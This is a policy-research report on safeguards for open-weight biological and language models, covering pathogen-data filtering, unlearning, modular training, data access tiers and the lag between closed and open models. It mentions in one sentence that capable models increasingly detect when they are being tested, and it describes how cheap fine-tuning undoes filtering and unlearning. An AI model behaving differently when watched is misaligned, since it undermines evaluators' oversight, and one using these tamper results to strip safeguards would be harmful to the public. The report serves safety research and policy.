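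Protein models help with drug design because many drugs work by binding tightly to one protein in the body. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit that develops the ESM family of protein models, used its open model ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 per cent of the small designs and 15 to 29 per cent of the antibody-based ones bound to their targets. None of these designs is a medicine yet. Drug development normally takes three to four years before trials in people begin, and the model mainly speeds up the first stage of that work.

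The phage result is also the best evidence for the worry about biological misuse, because it shows that a sequence model can help write the genome of a working virus. But the designers were specialists with a laboratory, the virus has only 11 genes, and 94 per cent of the designs failed. An amateur could do little with such a design, even with an AI agent running the software, because someone would still have to make the virus. The person most likely to misuse a sequence model is therefore a trained biologist, whereas the usual argument about chatbots concerns novices.

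### Publishing the weights without the viruses

Few developers of these models take precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found documented safeguards for only 1.4 per cent of those that weren't leading language models. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, are among the exceptions.

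Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins when it trained the open version of ESM3, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

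Biohub handled its 2026 protein model, ESMC 6B, differently. According to the model card, a safety team tested it for abilities relevant to misuse, and Biohub then published the weights. Biohub's guardrails against controlled pathogens and toxins apply only on its hosted service.

The exclusion had the effect Evo 2's developers wanted. Arc reports that it weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, and that attempts to generate proteins from dangerous viruses produced "effectively random" sequences. The weaker predictions are also the main drawback, because vaccine designers may need to predict the same mutations as an attacker. Black and colleagues warn that such limits could hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic.

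Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained the same protein model with and without viral data at five sizes. This direct comparison was not possible with Evo 2, which has no unfiltered version. Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins, which suggests that it does little harm to work unrelated to viruses. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, a filtered model gained only about 36 per cent as much from being larger as an unfiltered one did, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent.

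Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For mutations, this was the only family in which the team could be confident that filtering had reduced performance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well filtering works for other viruses.

A developer can also filter more narrowly. Removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses, about 0.1 per cent of the data, made the second-largest model worse at predicting viral sequences. The decline was roughly three-fifths as large as the decline from removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. A narrow filter would leave more of the data needed by researchers who study animal and plant viruses.

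### How far the filtering held up

Filtering protects an open model only if users can't easily restore what is missing. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a set of tests they introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. The tests measure how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations on a virus, and how deadly a strain is.

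Evo 2 regained the first ability for close relatives after less than an hour of further training on a single high-end chip. It could then predict the sequences of a virus species about as well as those of harmless DNA, even though the new training data covered only related species. For more distant relatives, a much longer run improved the predictions by about 20 per cent in one test and made no significant difference in another.

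The team compared the model's rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as released and 0.164 after about 29 hours of further training. The higher score was roughly level with that of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. Wei and colleagues used signals from Evo 2's internal layers to reach 0.159 without retraining it. Those signals also had a correlation of 0.46 with how deadly influenza strains were in mice.

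These results are better evidence that the filter is weak than that Evo 2 is dangerous. A correlation of 0.16 is a poor guide to which mutations matter, and ESM-2 is a weak baseline because it does relatively badly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. An ordinary text model with no training on genetic sequences reached about 0.26 on the influenza test, so part of Evo 2's 0.46 probably reflects patterns in that dataset. Wei and colleagues describe Evo 2's abilities as limited and not readily exploitable.

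Black and colleagues found a similarly partial recovery. They retrained Evo 2 on human viruses and tested whether it could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. None of its training data included that virus. The retrained model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An existing tool built for the task scored 0.8, so the retrained model added little risk for this purpose.

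Maiwald and colleagues confirmed in a later experiment that filtering can be reversed cheaply. Further training on viral sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. The cost rose with model size, and the team thinks it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

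The results are somewhat more encouraging about what remains inside a filtered model. In a test of protein structure that used the models' internal signals, filtering reduced accuracy on viral proteins by up to 2.8 percentage points. Filtering therefore removed some of the knowledge from inside the models, but the reduction in accuracy was small.

### Controlled access to pathogen data

If anyone can use public data to restore an ability missing from an open model, governments could try to control the data instead of the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter limits on access at each successive level.

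| Level | Data covered | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
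| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with more dangerous traits than natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside secure computing systems, without taking a copy away. The rules would cover only newly created data, regardless of who funded the research. An independent board would write them, and researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, likewise proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping access open in almost every other field.

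Jassi Pannu, who worked on both proposals, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads are anonymous and untraceable. In August 2026, RAND also recommended tiered access as one of nine measures against AI-assisted attacks.

Data access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer who otherwise finds the proposal compelling, raises this concern about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This exemption addresses much of the concern, but it can start only after officials recognise the outbreak, and scientists may also need restricted data on related viruses.

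Ordinary research could suffer too. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, says that biological data is open because its purpose is discovery and saving lives. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that secure systems are expensive, and want public money to build one that small laboratories can use. They also acknowledge a discouraging precedent in the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may use private genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

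A more basic problem is that much of the data is already public. Wei and colleagues collected more than ten million distinct human virus sequences from a public repository. Controls on new data can't stop anyone from using those sequences to undo Evo 2's filtering.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to require scarcer data, from experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in how it behaves. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their framework would need revision if models could learn enough from sequences. The evidence so far is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models depended on data from a given viral family to predict that family's sequences well, which supports restricting such data. But they also recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations by training on non-viral experiments,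 which the proposed rules would not restrict.

### Restricting data compared with restricting weights

Withholding a model's weights affects everyone who might use it, including researchers who design phages or cancer drugs, while data controls mostly burden virologists. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could even make open release easier, because developers would worry less about malicious fine-tuning if attackers couldn't get the data for it.

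Withholding weights also protects less when the training data and code are public, since others can train a replacement. At the computing prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, training their largest model from scratch would cost roughly $20,000, and training Biohub's much more heavily trained ESMC 6B would cost roughly $800,000. Evo 2 would be harder to replace, since training it took several months on more than 2,000 advanced chips. Epoch AI judges that progress in biological models depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. Data from difficult virus experiments may therefore be harder for an attacker to replace than a model.

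Restricting a model or its training data doesn't work once it has been published. A leaked dataset may do more lasting damage than a leaked model, because developers can use it to train every later generation of models. Data is easier to guard at first, since only laboratories with the right equipment and expertise can produce it. But controls on data would have to cover every country with major biological laboratories, or researchers could publish from a country without controls.

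Developers could also give only some people access to the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes matching access to the risk of the tool and the legitimacy of the user. This would let verified scientists use a model with its knowledge of viruses intact, which Evo 2's filtering does not. But a tool offered this way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and its developer would have to prevent approved users from passing on copies.

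For small sequence models, concern about biological misuse is a better reason to control a narrow set of new data than to withhold weights, because other people can rebuild the models cheaply from what is already public. The argument for withholding weights is stronger for a very large model that has learned dangerous abilities from public sequences alone, because data controls would come too late and few attackers could afford to train a replacement. No test on Evo 2 or ESM-2 has shown that such a model exists yet.

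## Safeguards built into weights, and the research that needs open models

Retraining quickly undoes data filtering in biological sequence models. Maiwald and colleagues did this with so few resources that they withheld their own models and retraining code. Filtering has held up better in language models, which is the main reason to doubt the second premise of the biological argument, that safeguards do not survive release. The premise is right about refusals, since people with the weights can remove those the developer trained into a model.

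Safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact underneath, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Researchers have therefore tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights, delete it afterwards, or confine it to parts of the model that a developer can remove.

### Filtering the training data

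*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of filtering in language models. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. They changed only the data between models.

The filter worked in two stages. The team drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about nine in ten, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, checked the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous. Running it took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier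 and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training set.

The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. But always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so the team dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests of general knowledge did not measurably fall.

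O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one, as *The Open-Weight Problem* notes. Defences that other researchers had added after training had failed within several hundred steps.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and suggest that getting good data is harder. The WMDP documents and tests together cost more than $200,000 to produce. The documents alone would have cost less, but truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which sets out 16 unsolved problems, calls it unclear whether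 data is a meaningful obstacle.

Filtering fails more clearly when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer if given a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, and a model with a search tool could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the user could run the same search, so the model would add little. This is only partly reassuring, because novices may not know what to look for or how to use what they find. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of biology might also search badly, as human novices do, but they know of no direct test on large models.

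Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, did stop the models from using the abstracts. But every defence failed once the team also trained the models further.

### How durable filtering looks in 2026

Later work raises doubts about the 2025 result. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology. For the filtered models, they removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. The largest filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

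O'Brien's models withstood about 3,000 times as much, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and common vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien's tests required knowledge of particular facts. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though the models also differed in size and subject.

Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. After every 50 steps of normal training, the model took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, to become worse at predicting them. This raised the amount of medical text needed to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone, though that is still a small amount of training. The advantage grew with model size. The model's general knowledge declined little, but its knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, declined more.

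Removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which a model contains no information about a dataset but recovers the missing ability in one training step. The example is artificial, and removing information may still help in practice.

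Casper and colleagues interpret OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning results for gpt-oss, a large commercial model, as showing that the filter on its training data was ineffective. They can't say why, because developers' reports often leave out how much data their filters removed. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field and worst when it targets a niche topic or an attitude, such as willingness to be abusive.

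### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer whose model already exists. Unlearning is meant for that case. Typically, the developer trains the model to do badly on text chosen for it to forget while still doing well on text chosen for it to retain. This takes far less compute than training a new model.

So far, the knowledge has usually come back. Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

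*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested, including its own, could resist further training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three models and found that light retraining could partly restore the deleted facts, and that questions requiring several steps of reasoning could also bring them out.

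Unlearning can also do damage that the usual tests miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers tend to check what a model has retained with a broad exam, only a small part of which covers microbiology. A model could still get a high overall score after losing much of the harmless knowledge closest to the deleted material, including knowledge a vaccine researcher might need.

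Unlearning is more useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The Gauss-Newton study found that a developer can reapply the deletion with little compute after a customer has fine-tuned the model through the developer's service. The developer can't do this to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

### Modular training

The newest approach lets the model learn hazardous material but controls where the knowledge is stored. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

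Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every hazardous subject. The general part of the model learns from ordinary text as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the general part and the virology module to make predictions, but the module does most of the learning. In the main experiment, the general part learned from only about half of the specialist batches. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

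The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models with four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be for most real data. After the team removed the labels from half the training text, the filtered model predicted the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model does 85 per cent of the way through training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM. Much of what the GRAM model learned from unlabelled papers on a subject still seems to have collected in the right module.

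Before an open release, the developer would have to delete the hazardous modules, since users could otherwise switch them on. Downloaders would get something close to a filtered model. Unlike filtering, deleting modules would let the developer keep the full version for vetted virologists without paying to train a second model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar division for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users.

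The tampering tests were mild. Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of what O'Brien's models withstood, and expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that bypassing the protection became relatively harder as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. But the attacker's data stayed the same size while the models and their training sets grew, so some of that trend was to be expected. Roland and colleagues also caution that the bigger models were still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were not supposed to know.

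Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into a working chatbot without blurring the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary biology for any method to separate.

### What access the research requires

Casper and colleagues group their 16 problems under training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged release, and tracing models after release. Several of these areas involve interpretability. The table sorts the main kinds of study by the access they need. Its last two columns are judgements.

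| Kind of study | Access required | Could a company's service replace open weights? | Could vetted access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Training data, code and computing power to train models from scratch | No | Only if the company trained new versions for outsiders |
| Unlearning and tamper resistance | Weights that researchers can alter and test again | Partly, through a fine-tuning service | Yes, if researchers could make any change they liked |
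| Interpretability | Weights and the signals inside the model as it runs | Mostly not | Yes for a planned project, less well for open-ended exploration |
| Outside audits | The model's answers, plus the weights if the developer will publish them | Often, if the model will stay closed | Yes, if auditors could publish freely |

Research on filtering depends least on anyone publishing a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues started from an openly available collection of web text and an existing open design, though they also used open-weight models as tools, including Llama 3.3, which compiled the list of terms. Their main expense was computing power, some of it donated. They released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how models that lack knowledge differ from models that suppress it, but withheld the hazardous text they had removed.

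Research on tamper resistance is the clearest case for access to weights. Outsiders discovered how weak unlearning was because they could obtain the altered models and attack them. A fine-tuning service allows a little of this, but the company decides which kinds of training it offers, and users can't edit the weights directly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of tests so that researchers can compare results. Casper and colleagues had found that no existing toolkit, including an earlier version of TamperBench, covered the full range of attacks.

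Interpretability researchers need to see a model's inner workings, which they can't do through ordinary services. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, independent researchers could examine a model close to the frontier without asking a company's permission. A vetted-access programme could give them the same technical access, but the company would choose who studies its model and probably which questions they pursue, and other scientists couldn't repeat the work unless they were given access too.

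Audits are the easiest kind of research to arrange without publishing the model. A company can give an auditor a version of its model with the refusals switched off, or even the weights. Tse and colleagues consider full access necessary for auditing an open release, because the auditor has to test what people might do to the model afterwards. The auditor's independence is harder to secure than access. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its work on gpt-oss. Open weights don't remove every obstacle either. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers attach legal terms that hinder good-faith safety testing.

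Developers can also give vetted users access to a model before releasing its weights. In August 2026, Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, cite this release as an example of the approach.

Research on tracing models can't be done with closed models, because it studies how altered copies spread. The tracing tools are still weak. Common modifications can erase the hidden marks that identify a model, and comparing every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise checks.

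### Whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, makes the broad claim, quoted by the blogger Willison, that open weights let many people examine models, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". NVIDIA's copy lists Meta, Reflection and Mistral, which all publish models, among the signatories. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also argues that safe open models let many people work on safety, but it acknowledges serious risks of misuse.

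In the statement Anthropic published three days later, Amodei denied that openness *necessarily* makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. But he also cited the work with AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

The letter's argument about finding vulnerabilities is well supported. The gap between what the inventors of unlearning methods reported and what outsiders later found is good evidence that having many independent testers helps. The evidence on developing safeguards is mixed. EleutherAI and a government institute did much of the best work on filtering, but AE Studio developed GRAM with computing support from Anthropic.

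Openness hasn't led most developers to adopt safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only gpt-oss's developer reported testing the effects of tampering, and none of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some companies may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open models.

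The letter's weakest argument is the one about improvement over time, because an attacker won't install a fix for an open model. Openness helps researchers find faults and protect the next model, but it does little to fix copies already in circulation.

The pre-release testing Amodei wants can show whether one model's safeguards withstand the attacks testers try. It would not settle the disagreement, because it cannot show whether open weights would help researchers develop better safeguards over several years.

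### Small models and frontier models

The effect of a restriction on safety research would depend mainly on which models it covered. O'Brien's models had 6.9 billion parameters, the largest GRAM model had 5 billion, and Glarou and Jaggi's had about 1 billion. All three teams trained their models from scratch. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, is more than a hundred times the size of any of them. A rule that covered only the most capable models would not have affected this work, but one that also covered models this small would have kept O'Brien and colleagues from sharing theirs.

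Other questions do require large models. Casper and colleagues don't know whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. They also note that the most capable models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, a behaviour researchers can't study properly in models too weak to show it.

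For these questions, a model somewhat behind the leading models may be good enough, as R1 was in 2025. If so, delaying the release of weights would harm safety research less than a permanent ban would. Vetted access could meet much of the remaining need, but only if companies granted it to people likely to embarrass them.

Some of the lost research would also matter less under a restriction, because its purpose is to make published weights safer. If no developer anywhere published a capable model, developers would have less need for models that resist tampering, but some need would remain because thieves could still steal weights and customers could misuse fine-tuning services. O'Brien and colleagues add that a closed model which resists tampering gives its developer stronger evidence that it really lacks a dangerous ability.

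A restriction in one country would be worse for safety, because developers elsewhere would keep publishing models that still needed safeguards. In the 2025 survey, Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of protection, and DeepSeek's and Z.AI's reports mentioned none of them.

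## How much time withholding weights buys

Withholding a dangerous model also keeps its abilities from attackers only until a developer in another country publishes a comparable one. Estimates from 2026 put that delay at roughly two to eight months for general ability.

### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually measure it by scoring many models on the same tests. For each open model, they find the first closed model that scored at least as well and count the time between that model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

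Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between closed and open models with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi was still the best open model. The 64-day figure is more relevant to withholding, since it is how long attackers had to wait for an open model of that ability. Raschka's figures for earlier releases range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek R1.

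Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found a longer lag of about eight months, which put the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI's method treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

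$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, against 91 for Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of moving software between programming languages, it scored 44 to Opus's 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into training data, so private tests are probably a better guide. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also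 found longer lags on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

The lag also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model was further behind on hacking than Epoch AI had found open models to be in general. By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four on cyber. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the same model was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks.

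| Estimate | Open model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
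| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

An attacker needs only one good model, so the lag of the best open model matters more here than that of a typical open model. An attacker with only an ordinary computer may have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the frontier, according to its list of research on *Open-weight models*.

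Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting from those earlier dates would give a longer lag. The difference matters most when a company keeps a model entirely private.

The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put that model at least four months behind and probably six, but argued that AI now progresses more each month than it used to. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, though both models came out in April.

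It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task models can complete. In Mozilla's data, the length of task doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag would shrink if both trends continued.

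A model can also be slightly behind on a general index but far behind in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported its launch as the end of a comfortable American advantage. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

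### The missing figure for biology

None of these estimates measures biology separately. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded how readily and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether its answers were correct. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

Meta's tests put the lag between closed and open models at roughly three and a half months on molecular biology and human pathogens. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, and Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, outscored the April version on both. The real lag could be longer, because another closed model may have reached those scores before Muse Spark, or shorter, because another open model may have matched them before Kimi K3. On Meta's 16 biological weapons tasks, an open model had already matched Muse Spark by April, so attackers would not have had to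 wait.

The best closed models may also be improving more slowly on biology tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump in biological ability. If closed models are levelling off on these tests, open models will soon match their scores, even if they remain behind in ways the tests miss.

For many users, refusals matter as much as ability. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question is weak evidence about ability, but the result illustrates how an open model can be more useful than a more capable closed model that refuses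 to answer.

### What the delay is worth

A simple formula shows how the length of the delay affects the case for withholding. Let $r$ be the expected number of deaths a year that an openly available ability would add, $s$ the share of attackers who would rely on this particular model, and $T$ the number of years until they can get a comparable one. Withholding the model then averts

$$H=r\,s\,T$$

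deaths. The table uses Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 deaths a year for $r$. The values of $s$ and $T$ are purely illustrative.

| Situation | Share relying on this model | Delay | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole frontier developer | 0.9 | 1 year | 90,000 |
| One of several, with a rival three months behind | 0.5 | 3 months | 12,500 |
| Coordinated delay by all capable developers | 0.9 | 2 years | 180,000 |

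In the first case, the developer has no close rival, so nearly every attacker who wants this ability has to wait. In the second, open models already in circulation are almost as good, so half the attackers could use one of those, and the rest wait only three months before a rival publishes an equally capable model. In the third, all the developers who could build such a model agree to withhold it for two years. If there is an even chance that the agreement breaks down and somebody publishes after three months, the expected delay falls to about thirteen and a half months and the deaths averted to about 101,000.

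Disagreement about the danger matters far more than disagreement about the lag. The lag estimates differ by a factor of about four, but someone who thinks Greenblatt's guess is a hundred times too high would put the second case at 125 deaths instead of 12,500.

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that attacks happen at a steady rate, so a shorter period of exposure means fewer of them. If a few determined people will attack as soon as they can, a delay mostly postpones the same attacks. The delay then saves lives only if defences improve in the meantime or some attackers give up or get caught.

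### Whether rivals make withholding pointless

A common objection to withholding is that someone else will release a comparable model anyway. If someone already has, $s$ is close to zero and withholding averts almost nothing. Meta relied on this reasoning for Code World Model, and OpenAI partly relied on it for gpt-oss. If a rival will publish a comparable model in three months regardless, withholding still delays access by three months.

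The objection was strong in December 2026 against a restriction that covered only American developers. On Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded a better model, at least in general ability. An American restriction would have delayed attackers only if it had stopped someone from publishing a model stronger than Kimi's. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, but Anthropic was already keeping its weights private.

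Supporters of restriction can reply that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies are each about to finish an equally dangerous model. Each reasons that the other four will publish, so its own restraint would achieve little. All five then publish and lose the entire delay that joint restraint would have produced. In the illustrative table, only 12,500 deaths depend on the decision of a company acting alone, while 180,000 depend on the group's decision.

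This reply is a good argument for a rule or agreement that binds all five companies, but it does not make one company's restraint more effective. If the other four will publish anyway, the fifth still gains only a few months by withholding its weights. But companies may be too quick to assume that their rivals will publish regardless. Companies cite rivals' releases to justify their own, so one that publishes first may encourage releases it thought were inevitable.

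### Making the delay longer

A company that keeps its weights private can still shorten its lead by selling access to the model, because rivals can distil it. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

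According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. If Kratsios is right, distillation can help a rival within weeks of a model's release, though five weeks left little time for it to shape more than the final stages of Kimi K3's training.

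The US Treasury has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models. A government could also restrict who may use the closed model, but the one recent attempt blocked more people than it targeted. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

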